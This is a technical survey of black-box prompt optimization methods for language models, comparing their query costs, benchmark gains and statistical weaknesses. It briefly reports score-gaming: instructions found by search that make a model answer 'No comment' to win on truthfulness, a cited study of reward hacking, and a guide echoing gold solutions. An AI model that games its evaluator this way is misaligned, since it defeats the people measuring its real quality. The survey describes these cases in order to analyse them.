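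With RoBERTa-large as the classifier and 16 examples per label, five-token prompts from RLPrompt averaged 75.8% over seven tasks. The best version of Black-Box Tuning averaged 74.7%, training all the weights 69.5%, handwritten prompts 68.6% and AutoPrompt 56.7%. In their own comparison, Diao and colleagues found RLPrompt level with Black-Box Tuning and 2.5 points behind their method, BDPL. Each team ranked its own method first, and the gaps between these three methods are small enough that differences in tuning could explain them.

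Deng and colleagues tested only open models and say they had not tried GPT-3. Their best prompts were gibberish, such as "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either" for changing the sentiment of a sentence, and forcing the prompts to be fluent made the results much worse. Prompts trained on small models often worked as well on larger ones, but prompts trained on larger models did much worse on smaller ones. Rakotonirina and colleagues likewise found that prompts from larger surrogates tend to transfer worse.

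### ExecTune: a new hint for every question

In *EXECTUNE*, Lingam, Golatkar and colleagues (2026) apply the same approach to current kinds of models, using only text. A small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, reads each question and writes a strategy for solving it. A closed model then answers the question with the strategy in its prompt. The closed models were Claude 3.5 Haiku for mathematics and Claude 3 Haiku for programming. Both were queried through the real API and are now several generations old.

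Training the small model, the guide, takes two stages. In the first stage, a stronger model (normally Claude Sonnet 4.5) writes strategies for the training problems, and Haiku tries to use them to solve the problems. If Haiku fails, the stronger model revises its strategy. The guide learns to imitate the strategies that worked. In the second stage, the guide writes its own strategies and receives a reward based mainly on whether Haiku's answer is correct. A strategy in the wrong format earns nothing. The guide loses reward if Haiku does worse with the strategy than without it, and gains some if a judge model finds that the strategy is useful and doesn't contain the final answer.

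| | GSM8K | KodCode | HumanEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guide alone | 73.4% | 47.5% | 71.4% |
| Haiku alone | 70.9% | 68.7% | 73.2% |
| Haiku with the untrained guide | 73.5% | 72.6% | 79.3% |
| Haiku with the ExecTune guide | 93.6% | 84.0% | 91.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | 90.9% | 83.3% | 84.2% |

The largest gain, almost 23 points on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, is not the most convincing. Before training, the guide alone did slightly better than Haiku, and it was then trained on thousands of similar problems. It may have learned to do most of the solving itself and leave Haiku only the last step. The judge's check for final answers would not prevent this. Lingam and colleagues don't report how well the guide would do if trained to answer the same problems directly.

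The programming results are better evidence that the guide helps Haiku use its own abilities. On KodCode, the guide alone solved fewer than half the problems, yet its strategies raised Haiku's score by 15 points. On HumanEval, which was not part of the training, Haiku gained 18 points. One strategy shown in the paper mentions what "the gold solution uses", although the guide was not given a solution. The stronger model was given the solutions when it wrote the training strategies, and the guide seems to have learned the phrase from those strategies.

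ExecTune requires the customer to run the guide on every new question, and to train it again if the closed model changes enough. This gives each question its own wording, which a single prompt for the whole task can't do, but it doesn't produce a prompt that the customer could copy into another program.

### Getting a gradient from old queries

Finite differences spend new queries on every step. Hu, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Localized Zeroth-Order Prompt Optimization*, estimate the slope from queries already made. Their method, ZOPO, starts with a language model that writes several hundred candidate prompts. A second model turns each one into a vector $z$, so that similar prompts lie near each other. ZOPO then fits a smooth surface, called a Gaussian process, through the accuracies measured so far. The slope of this surface at the current prompt is the gradient estimate, $\mu(z)$, and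 the next prompt is

$$z_{\text{next}} = \text{the candidate nearest to } z + \eta\,\mu(z)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. If the surface is too uncertain around the current prompt, ZOPO first tests some neighbouring candidates.

ZOPO's gradient differs from the one AutoPrompt uses. It shows how accuracy changes across another model's embeddings of ready-made prompts, and gives no information about the closed model's own embeddings. But estimating it requires only text from the closed model, and every prompt ZOPO tests is a readable sentence.

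Hu and colleagues tested ZOPO on ChatGPT with a budget of 165 queries, each of which scored one prompt on a validation set. If that set had 200 examples, the budget would equal 33,000 ordinary queries, or about $165 on GPT-6.1 Sol under the earlier assumptions. ZOPO was compared with four other methods that also search without access to the model's gradients, and it did best on 14 of 20 simple tasks, including four ties. On GSM8K, it raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 71.8% with "Let's think step by step" to 75.4% with "Let's find the solution by using the given information." The other methods found prompts that scored 74.3% to 74.5%, so most of the gain didn't depend on ZOPO's estimated gradient.

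The list of candidates can matter more than the search, because ZOPO can only choose among the prompts on its list, and no gradient will help if none of them is good. On the task of naming the second letter of a word, ZOPO reached 25.7% when the small open model Vicuna-13B wrote the candidates, while a simpler method reached 74.7%. With candidates written by ChatGPT and a different model to embed them, ZOPO reached 96.7%. The same changes lowered its score on finding rhymes from 100% to 61%.

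| Method | Sent to the model | Needed back | Size of the search | Tested on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black-Box Tuning | Vectors | Label scores | 8,000 calls, each on all training examples | Open model treated as closed |
| BBTv2 | Vectors for every layer | Label scores | 8,000 calls, as above | Open models treated as closed |
| BDPL | Text | Label probabilities | Up to 8,000 calls on RoBERTa | GPT-3's API and an open model |
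| RLPrompt | Text | Label probabilities | Up to 8,000 calls in Diao and colleagues' test | Open models treated as closed |
| ExecTune | Text | Text | Not reported | Claude's API |
| ZOPO | Text | Text | 165 prompts, each on a validation set | ChatGPT's API |

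## Editing and rewriting prompts by trial and score

ZOPO searches only a list of prompts that a language model wrote beforehand. Other methods produce new candidates during the search, by editing the best prompt so far or asking a language model for another one. Like Jiang and colleagues' paraphrase search, they propose candidates and score them on labelled examples, but they use a much wider range of edits. They don't estimate a gradient, and most need only the model's text output.

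### Editing an instruction phrase by phrase

Prasad, Hase and colleagues (2022), in *GRIPS*, started from instructions that people had written for human annotators. Their method, GrIPS, uses a parser to split the instruction into phrases. It then makes each candidate with one random edit:

- delete a phrase
- swap two phrases
- replace a phrase with a paraphrase from a separate model
- add back a phrase that an earlier edit deleted.

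In each round, GrIPS scores five candidates on 100 labelled examples. If the best one scores higher than the current instruction, it becomes the new starting point. The search ends after ten rounds, or earlier if two rounds in a row bring no improvement. It therefore takes at most 5 × 10 × 100 = 5,000 model evaluations, plus 100 for the original instruction.

The score is not plain accuracy. It is

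$$\text{balanced accuracy} + 10H, \qquad H = -\sum_{y} p_y \ln p_y$$

where balanced accuracy counts every label equally and $p_y$ is the share of the model's answers that are $y$. In a two-way task, $H$ is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 0.69 if it gives each answer half the time. A prompt with 55% balanced accuracy and evenly split answers scores 61.9, which beats a prompt with 58% that makes the model answer "yes" nine times out of ten (61.3). The bonus steers the search away from prompts that merely push the model towards one label. Without it, accuracy on GPT-2 XL fell by 1.5 points.

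Prasad and colleagues tested GrIPS on eight binary classification tasks with GPT-2 XL and two sizes of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Original instruction | After GrIPS | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | 49.5% | 58.9% | 9.36 |
| InstructGPT babbage | 55.8% | 60.1% | 4.29 |
| InstructGPT curie (larger) | 63.7% | 66.1% | 2.36 |

Always answering with each task's most common label scores 59.8%. After the search, GPT-2 XL still scored below that and babbage barely above it, so the two larger gains came on models that could hardly do the tasks. The smallest gain, on curie, is the most relevant to someone who already has a working prompt.

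One run over all eight tasks cost $20–25 on babbage and $125–175 on curie. Prasad and colleagues left out the largest InstructGPT model to save money. Today, 5,000 queries to GPT-6.1 Sol would cost about $25 under the earlier assumptions, or slightly more with long instructions.

Because GPT-2 XL's weights are public, GrIPS could also be compared on that model with methods that use gradients, including adapters, which are small trainable layers added to the model.

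| Method | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Original instruction | 48.4% |
| Prefix-tuning | 53.3% |
| GrIPS | 53.7% |
| Adapters | 55.1% |
| Training all the weights | 55.9% |
| GrIPS, keeping the five best instructions each round | 56.5% |

These results look like a tie between searching with and without gradients, but the evidence is weak. The test had only 800 examples, which gives a standard error of almost 2 points. The gradient methods trained on just 80 examples, with 20 more set aside, and never saw the instruction that GrIPS started from. None of the methods reached the 59.8% that always guessing the same answer gets on the larger test set. A hundred examples were apparently too few to teach GPT-2 XL these tasks with any of these methods.

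Prasad and colleagues also rewrote the instructions by hand, following published guidelines, and accuracy changed by less than a point on each model. GrIPS did better, even though some of its edits made no sense. For a task of labeling tweets as positive or negative, the instruction that worked better on curie reads "in this task, you are given a text from tweets. In this task." It no longer includes the labels or any request. For a task about harmful language, the search deleted the definition of "toxicity", and accuracy rose again.

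The meaning of the instructions still had some effect on these models' performance. When Prasad and colleagues replaced the original instructions with generic text and a list of the possible labels, both InstructGPT models lost about 3 points, while GPT-2 XL gained 3.5.

### Having a model work out the instruction

GrIPS can't add information that was missing from the original instruction, but a language model can if it sees examples of the task. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea in a method called APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer). APE gives a model five inputs with their correct outputs and asks what the instruction was. If the inputs are singular nouns and the outputs are their plurals, a good answer is an instruction to write the plural. Repeating the request gives 50 candidate instructions.

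APE saves queries by dropping weak candidates early. It scores all of them on a few examples, keeps the better ones, scores those on new examples, and repeats this until only a few are left to score on the full training set. For instance, scoring 50 candidates on 200 examples would take 10,000 queries. Scoring all 50 on 20 examples, the best 10 on another 80, and the best 3 on the last 100 takes 1,000 + 800 + 300 = 2,100 queries. However, a good candidate may score poorly on its first 20 examples and be dropped.

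Zhou and colleagues tested APE with InstructGPT on 24 simple language tasks. They averaged the middle half of the scores to limit the influence of very easy and very hard tasks. APE's instructions scored 0.810 and human-written ones scored 0.749. The human instructions came with the dataset, and people had checked that they were correct, but APE could test 50 instructions on the model itself. That selection seems to matter a lot. When Zhou and colleagues varied the number of candidates from 4 to 128 on six of the tasks, APE needed 64 to match the human instructions.

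Zhou and colleagues considered two scores, accuracy and the log probability of the right answer. Accuracy requires only the model's text output, while log probability requires an API that reports the probability of a given answer, even one the model would not have chosen. They made accuracy the default because it was more closely correlated with results on test examples, although they had expected log probability to be the better guide because it registers small improvements.

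This is compatible with the earlier point that the loss guides a search better than accuracy, because the two searches differ. AutoPrompt has to detect the tiny effect of changing one token, while APE compares whole instructions, many of which fail outright. Log probability also depends on how likely the model is to produce the exact wording of the answer, which can differ between instructions that work equally well.

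APE can also ask the model for variations on the best instructions and score those. This raised the average quality of the candidates, but the best score stayed about the same, and improvement stopped after three rounds. Zhou and colleagues therefore left rewriting out of the standard version.

### Keeping a history of scores

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, made repeated rounds of prompt writing much more effective by telling the model how earlier prompts had scored. Their method, OPRO, gives a language model the 20 best instructions so far with their accuracies, sorted from worst to best, and three examples of the task. It then asks for a new instruction with a higher score. Each step produces eight new instructions, which OPRO scores and adds to the history.

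Showing the model earlier instructions with their scores, as OPRO does, clearly improved results on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. When the model wrote 50 instructions at once, none beat the starting prompt, "Let's solve the problem", with which Google's PaLM 2-L solved 60.8% of the test problems. OPRO found "Let's do the math!", which raised this to 76.3%, after about 40 instructions. APE's rewriting step asks for variations on a good instruction without showing the model which others did worse.

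The best OPRO prompt for PaLM 2-L, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", scored 80.2%, compared with 71.8% for "Let's think step by step". Yang and colleagues report the instruction with the highest test accuracy, which slightly inflates the score, but with 1,319 test problems this explains only a small part of the gain. On text-bison, another Google model, the best OPRO prompt beat the best existing one by only 3 points.

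A full run of 200 steps, with eight instructions per step and each instruction scored on about 260 problems, takes roughly 418,000 queries and costs about $2,100 on GPT-6.1 Sol. Most of the gain came early, however. "Let's do the math!" had appeared by the sixth step, after about 12,500 queries.

Instructions that look alike can score very differently, which makes searching by small edits harder. On PaLM 2-L, "Let's think step by step" got 71.8% and "Let's solve the problem together" got 60.5%, but "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", which combines the two, got 49.4%. APE found a longer prompt, "Let's work this out in a step by step way to be sure ..." It beat "Let's think step by step" by 2.3 points on InstructGPT but scored 13 points lower on PaLM 2-L.

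### Crossing two prompts

Combining prompts is the main idea of evolutionary search. In *EvoPrompt*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023) kept a population of ten prompts, some written by people and some by a language model. In the genetic version, the program picks two parent prompts, and GPT-3.5 merges them, then changes the result slightly. Once there are ten new prompts, the program keeps the best ten of the twenty.

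The program picks a prompt with score $s_i$ as a parent with probability $s_i / \sum_j s_j$. This favours better prompts only slightly when the scores are close. If the ten scores are spread evenly from 70 to 80, the best prompt has a 10.7% chance of selection and the worst 9.3%. The preference for better prompts must therefore come mostly from discarding the weaker half. Consistent with this, choosing parents with equal probability lowered the average result on two tasks only from 48.2 to 47.5.

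The second version adapts differential evolution, a method for vectors of numbers that builds a new vector from three old ones:

$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{a} + F(\mathbf{b} - \mathbf{c})$$

Here $F$ is a fixed number that sets the size of the change. Text can't be subtracted, so GPT-3.5 imitates each operation. It finds the parts where prompts $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{c}$ differ, changes them, and works them into the best prompt so far, which serves as $\mathbf{a}$. It then crosses the result with a prompt from the population, and the program keeps the higher-scoring of that prompt and the new one. Parts that $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{c}$ share stay the same, on the theory that parts common to good prompts are useful. When GPT-3.5 could change the shared parts too, accuracy at telling subjective from objective sentences fell from 75.6% to 69.9%.

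That task also accounts for much of EvoPrompt's overall gain on Alpaca-7B, a small open model. The handwritten prompt scored 49.8%, about chance, and differential evolution added almost 26 points. On three two-label review datasets, where the handwritten prompts already scored 89–94%, neither version of EvoPrompt gained more than 1.5 points. Across seven tasks, differential evolution averaged about 3 points more than APE. On 22 harder reasoning tasks with GPT-3.5, its average gain over "Let's think step by step" was 3.5 points in a single run.

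Yang and colleagues compared EvoPrompt with OPRO on GSM8K, and both versions of EvoPrompt made the prompts worse. They blame the lack of task examples, without which GPT-3.5 could only recombine what the old prompts contained. But they also started EvoPrompt from two generic prompts, while Guo and colleagues had designed it to start from ten, including some good ones.

### When outputs can only be compared

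All these methods score prompts, but several use the scores for little more than ranking. Greedy GrIPS uses them only to pick the best of six instructions. Differential evolution uses them only to determine whether the new prompt beats the old one and which prompt leads overall. The genetic version uses scores to pick parents, but Guo and colleagues also tried tournaments, in which the best of a few randomly drawn prompts becomes a parent. Tournaments need only a ranking and did almost as well, with 48.0 against 48.2.

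Such a search could therefore run on comparisons alone. This would suit tasks like summarizing, where nobody has a single right answer but a person or a second model can read two summaries and pick the better one. The searcher would run both prompts on the same inputs and count wins. If the better prompt wins a share $0.5 + d$ of the comparisons, its lead is twice the standard error after about

$$n \approx \left(\frac{2 \times 0.5}{d}\right)^2$$

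comparisons, or 100 for a prompt that wins 60% of the time and 400 for one that wins 55%. Each comparison takes two answers and a judgement.

OPRO gives some idea of what a search loses without numerical scores. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues listed the old instructions from worst to best but hid their accuracies. The search did worse than when the accuracies were shown, presumably because the model could no longer distinguish large differences in accuracy from small ones. The program still sorted the list by accuracy, so the experiment leaves out the errors a real judge would make.

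A judge can also give high scores to unhelpful answers. Zhou and colleagues used APE to find instructions for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and used separate models to judge whether the answers were true and whether they were informative. Some of the instructions scored very high on truthfulness because they led the model to answer "No comment". Searching for both qualities together worked better, with over 40% of answers both true and informative, compared with 30% for a human-written prompt.

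### Smaller gains on larger models

GrIPS's gain on Meta's OPT models fell steadily as the models grew, from 6.9 points with 1.3 billion weights to 5.4 with 30 billion. In 2025, Zhou and colleagues at Huawei and Zhejiang Lab (a different team from APE's) tested whether this trend continues in much larger models. They ran EvoPrompt and two other methods on DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion weights, and on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

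The average gains, as percentages of the starting score, were 0.9% and 1.2% on two classification tasks, 1.0% on summarizing text and 2.0% on simplifying it. The gains in points are smaller on most tasks. EvoPrompt raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on five-way sentiment classification from 56.0% to 56.6%, or three more correct answers out of 500.

The team ran EvoPrompt on Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion weights to isolate the effect of size. On the sentiment task, the relative gain was 12% for the smallest model and 5.9% for the largest, compared with 1.1% for DeepSeek V3. They attribute this to better prompts often adding a hint that a large model doesn't need, such as that the text is a news article. Relative gains exaggerate the trend somewhat, because the same 6-point gain is 12% of a score of 50 but 8% of a score of 75. The team did not test any reasoning models.

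Results from 2026 suggest that a model's size or strength alone doesn't determine how much it gains from prompt optimization. On the chess puzzles of Lesort and colleagues, the weakest of the eight models, GPT-4o Mini, solved about 6% both before and after optimization. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite started at 26.3% and had the largest gain, 7.6 points. GPT-5.6 Luna started at 31.7%. None of the six methods improved its score, and one that inserts solved examples into the prompt lowered it to 23.2%.

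Four of the eight models improved significantly with at least one method, in 14 combinations of model and method. Lesort and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests, so about two such results would be expected by chance. COPRO, the method closest to OPRO, rewrites the instruction using scores alone and had the smallest effect of the six methods. On Flash Lite, trying different sets of solved examples gained 6.9 points without changing the instruction.

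For strong reasoning models, Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, found almost no gains. They ran four kinds of search on qwen3.8-flash, including one that changes parts of a prompt such as the role, the constraints and the output format. No search clearly beat the original prompt. They distinguish what a prompt can fix from what it can't:

- **Format and instructions.** A better prompt can help if the model misunderstands the task or answers in the wrong form.
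- **Missing knowledge.** On 190 difficult science questions, five approaches all scored between 85% and 87%.
- **Too little room.** When Yang and Li cut the model off after 150 tokens, its score fell to 0.15 out of 1, and no prompt raised it.

The distinction is plausible and fits the other results. The small gains on DeepSeek V3, for example, came on tasks whose format was already simple. But most of Yang and Li's tests used 20 examples, too few to rule out a moderate gain. In one large exception, a method that reflects on errors raised GPT-6's score on a financial task by about 0.14. Yang and Li attribute a quarter of that gain to the prompt having reconstructed the marking scheme.

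Other recent results are equally hard to interpret because the tests were small. In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026), OPRO raised GPT-5.5's score from 52% to 57% on a set of 40 security review cases. On a second set, of 49 cases, Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 37% to 45%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 71% to 69%. Each change amounts to between one and four cases.

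Stronger models may help more when they write prompts than when they follow them. A side experiment in *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) used a task that balances answer quality against privacy. The model revising the prompt received the outputs and one overall score, but not separate scores for quality and privacy. The final prompt scored 84.2% when GPT-4.1 Mini revised it, 85.3% with GPT-5 and 93.3% with Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5 reached 93.1% once it received the separate scores. Opus apparently inferred from the outputs what the overall score left out.

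In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, Gong and Wen (2026) compared about 20,000 pairs of successive prompts from three optimization programs. Their main analysis covered tasks that require following a sequence of steps. On these tasks, edits that asked the model to monitor its own reasoning were associated with gains about 6 points higher than those from other edits, while edits that added irrelevant or redundant text were associated with gains 6 points lower. Of the 60 relationships they tested, only these two remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The programs chose their edits in response to earlier failures, so the edits may not have caused the differences.

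### Overfitting to the score set

A prompt can win a search by luck, as in the earlier coin-toss example, and a larger score set reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose 50 candidates, the most that GrIPS tries, all have a true accuracy of 60%. On 100 examples, each measured accuracy has a standard error of 4.9 points, and the highest of 50 independent draws is on average 2.25 standard errors above the mean. The winner would therefore score about 71%, despite being no better than the other candidates. With 20 examples it would score about 85%, and with 1,000 about 63.5%. Real candidates get mostly the same examples right and wrong, so luck usually raises the winning score by less than this.

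When Prasad and colleagues cut the number of examples used to score prompts for babbage from 100 to 20, the gain on test examples shrank from 4.3 points to 1.0. OPRO's accuracy on its own training examples was often 5 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on test examples. Yang and colleagues found this gap less harmful than it sounds, because accuracy on separate validation examples rose and fell along with training accuracy. If every candidate's score is inflated by about the same amount, the scores still rank the candidates correctly.

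In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) had GPT-5 revise prompts for two smaller OpenAI models on five benchmarks. The average gain was 7.9 points on the validation examples but 5.2 on the test examples, so about a third of the apparent improvement disappeared. Scores on a smaller set can miss even larger differences between prompts. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) describes two prompts that both got 16 of 24 development examples right but differed by 8.3 points on 120 new ones.

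The search can also produce prompts that are worse than the original. In *MAGE* (2026), prompts optimized on 30 examples scored 34.0% on the test, while the original prompt scored 62.4%. The test had only 50 questions, but a 28-point difference is too large to be luck. Random variation among equally good candidates can't cause such a loss, so the search must have changed the prompts in a way that suited the 30 examples but lowered scores on others.

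A language model that rewrites prompts can add rules for the particular cases it has seen. According to *TextReg* (2026), overfitted prompts often grow longer and collect such narrow rules. They may still work on new examples from the same source but fail on harder or slightly different ones, which an ordinary test set would not reveal. GrIPS is less able to add such rules because most of its edits delete or rearrange existing text.

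Dyagin, Kulin and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with Prompt Distillation*, tried to keep details from single examples out of the prompt by compressing it. In their method, a language model revises four versions of a prompt, each after seeing five different examples. The model then shortens each version to a few sentences and merges them into one. On a small open model, this beat GrIPS by 15% in relative terms on classification tasks. But they did not test the method without the compression step, so the gain may come from having a language model write the prompts rather than from compressing them.

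## Written criticism in place of a gradient

GrIPS and EvoPrompt change a prompt and then test whether the change helped. Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, started from the prompt's mistakes instead. They asked a language model what was wrong with the prompt, then asked it to fix the fault. They called the criticism a textual gradient. The method sends and receives only text, so it works through any API.

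### How a criticism differs from a gradient

If $g$ is the gradient of the loss, a step of gradient descent with learning rate $\gamma$ changes the loss by about

$$\Delta L \approx -\gamma \lVert g \rVert^2$$

where $\lVert g \rVert$ is the gradient's length. The change is negative unless the gradient is zero, so for a smooth loss, a small enough step is certain to help.

A written criticism gives a less exact direction than a gradient does. For example, "The prompt doesn't explain how to treat mixed reviews" describes a fault that many different edits would address. The critic model is given only the prompt and a few mistakes, so its explanation of the cause is a guess. Even when the same model answers the questions and writes the criticism, it doesn't compute a gradient through its own weights.

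Unlike a gradient, a criticism also has no magnitude to show how steeply the loss changes, so Pryzant and colleagues leave the amount of rewriting to the model.

The gradient of an average loss is the average of the gradients for each example, so (2, −1) from one example and (−2, 1) from another cancel out. Written criticisms such as "too strict" and "too lenient" don't cancel this way. *APRIL* (Zhong, Jiang and Khurshid, 2025), which optimizes prompts for writing software functions, joins the criticisms of all failed tasks into one long text, so the editing model has to resolve any contradictions.

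Finally, even a small edit can make a prompt much worse. In OPRO's tests, a blend of two similar instructions did far worse than either. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) still writes the update as $p_{t+1} = p_t \oplus g(p_t)$, where $\oplus$ means that a language model applies the criticism $g$ to the prompt $p_t$. The formula resembles gradient descent, but it has no learning rate and does not imply that $p_{t+1}$ is better than $p_t$.

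### From mistakes to new prompts

The method of Pryzant and colleagues, ProTeGi, therefore tests its edits. Each round has five steps:

1. Run the prompt on 64 training examples and collect the mistakes.
2. Show a language model the prompt with four mistakes at a time, and ask for four reasons why the prompt could have caused them.
3. For each reason, ask for a prompt that fixes the problem.
4. Ask for two paraphrases of each new prompt.
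5. Score the candidates and keep the best four for the next round.

For each old prompt, 16 mistakes would give 16 criticisms, 16 edited prompts and 32 paraphrases. ProTeGi keeps eight of these 48 new prompts at random, so four old prompts lead to 32 candidates.

To save queries, ProTeGi doesn't test all candidates equally. It repeatedly picks the candidate with the highest value of

$$Q(p) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N(p)}}$$

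and tests it on a few more examples. $Q(p)$ is the candidate's estimated score so far, $N(p)$ the number of examples it has had, $t$ the current round of testing, and $c$ a constant. The second term is large for candidates with few tests, so an unlucky start doesn't eliminate a good prompt. With an average of 25 tests per candidate, this rule led to a score of 0.66 on detecting false statements, compared with 0.59 when every candidate got the same number of tests. The score is F1, which balances how many of the flagged items are correct against how many of the correct items the model flags.

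### One round on film reviews

Suppose the starting prompt is "Is this film review positive? Answer Yes or No." It gets 40 of 50 reviews right. Its mistakes include two mixed reviews:

- "Gorgeous to look at, superbly acted, and I checked my watch every ten minutes." The model answers yes, but the label is no.
- "The plot is nonsense and I have already booked to see it again." The model answers no, but the label is yes.

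The critic gives two reasons. The prompt doesn't explain how to judge a review with both praise and complaints, and it doesn't warn about sarcasm. The editing step uses each reason to write a new prompt, and a paraphrase of the first new prompt gives a third.

| Candidate | Source | Correct out of 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is this film review positive? | Starting prompt | 40 |
| Does the reviewer recommend the film overall, despite any mixed remarks? | First criticism | 44 |
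| Weighing praise against complaints, would this reviewer tell a friend to go? | Paraphrase of the first edit | 45 |
| Is this film review positive? Reviewers are often sarcastic. | Second criticism | 37 |

If the search keeps two prompts, it continues with the second and third. The sarcasm warning sounded reasonable but made the model more likely to treat sincere praise as sarcasm, a problem visible only in the scores. The paraphrase leads by one review, which could easily be luck. The published algorithm would select only among the new prompts, excluding the starting one.

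### How much the criticism added

Pryzant and colleagues tested ProTeGi with GPT-3.5 on four classification tasks, starting from prompts that engineers had written in one quick pass. ProTeGi improved on these prompts by 15.3% on average and beat a paraphrase-only search with the same number of candidates by 3.9%. Paraphrasing and selection alone would therefore have produced most of the gain. The figures use the best test score among the final prompts, which makes every method look slightly better than it is.

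Test scores peaked after about three rounds. The full search still did somewhat better than generating every candidate in a single round, scoring 0.67 against 0.63 on false statements.

### GEPA

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives the critic much more information. It is designed for systems that call a language model several times, perhaps with a search engine or other tools in between. The critic gets a full record of each attempt, including the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. It also gets any text from the grader, such as a compiler's error message or a list of requirements the answer failed to meet.

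GEPA keeps a pool of prompts and repeats this cycle:

1. Pick a prompt from the pool and run the system on a small batch of training tasks.
2. Have a language model read the records, work out what went wrong, and rewrite the prompt. If the system has several prompts, rewrite one at a time.
3. Run the new version on the same batch and discard it if the score hasn't improved.
4. Otherwise, score it on a separate validation set and add it to the pool.

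Agrawal and colleagues call the rewriting step reflective mutation. For questions that need several documents, the starting prompt was only an instruction to produce a search query. GEPA's version included instructions to use the second search to find whatever the first had missed and to avoid rephrasing the question.

The choice in step 1 uses a Pareto front, which here means the prompts that do best on at least one validation task. Suppose the pool holds four prompts with these scores:

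| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.58 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.50 |

A greedy search would always revise B. GEPA revises A half the time, because A leads on two of the four tasks. It revises B and C a quarter of the time each and never revises D. A and C may each contain a useful rule that B lacks, and revising only B could lose both rules. In tests on four tasks with the small open model Qwen3 8B, this selection rule gained 12.4 points on average. Always revising the best prompt gained 6.1, and a beam of four prompts, as in ProTeGi, gained 5.1.

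A customer of a closed model can run GEPA but often cannot see the model's full reasoning, so the critic has to rely more on tool calls and results.

### GEPA against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights. GRPO samples several attempts at each task and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. They gave GRPO 24,000 runs on each of six benchmarks, counting each attempt by the whole system as one run. The table shows results with Qwen3 8B.

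| Benchmark | Start | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA (questions needing several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
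| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 35x fewer" runs than GRPO comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 runs. Over its full budget, GEPA used about a sixth as many runs as GRPO on average. It used most of them only to score prompts on the validation set. The critic needed records from only 79 to 737 runs to reach the best prompts.

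GRPO might have improved much further with more training. It gained only one point on HotpotQA, and Agrawal and colleagues mention other projects that used hundreds of thousands of runs. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, trained until the scores levelled off, which took roughly 20 to 160 times as many model calls as GEPA. They also used the trained model's attempts to help GEPA, aiming to combine "the performance advantages of RL" with readable prompts. The evidence that GEPA needs fewer runs is therefore stronger than the evidence that it produces a better system.

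In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA on two newer open models, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the critic. On 250 competition mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen3.8-27B. Some of DeepSeek's gain came from format, since its final prompt required exact values instead of decimals and nothing outside the answer box.

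Neither model improved on HotpotQA. With Qwen, GEPA returned the one-line starting prompt unchanged. This doesn't contradict the original result, because the original system had to search for the relevant paragraphs, and much of what GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B was about searching. Giummarra and colleagues supplied those paragraphs with each question.

*Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) tests a control that uses no criticism. Much like APE, it has a model write prompts from randomly chosen examples. On GPT-4.1 Mini, the control matched GEPA's average over the six benchmarks with 1,761 runs instead of 3,936, and cost $7.70 instead of $11.34. GEPA was 6 points ahead on HotpotQA and did better on LiveBench-Math, while the control did better on following instructions. The matching average comes from a single trial of the control, and Chen gave it a larger budget on HoVer after a small one did poorly.

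### Testing the metaphor

If criticism worked like a gradient, false criticism should ruin the search. Melcer, Chen and colleagues tested this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult science questions, logic puzzles about liars, and arithmetic with invented operators (*Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, 2025).

Their standard method imitates the chain rule. One request asks how the answer should change to get a better evaluation, a second asks how the prompt should change to produce such an answer, and a third updates the prompt. Each search took ten steps, with three training questions per step. Melcer and colleagues then changed one part at a time:

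- **Wrong answers.** They gave the critic false answers as the correct ones. Test accuracy did not fall significantly in any comparison.
- **No answers.** Leaving out the correct answers hurt only on the logic puzzles, and only when the search accepted every new prompt without testing it.
- **One request instead of three.** This was significantly worse only on the logic puzzles, again without testing.
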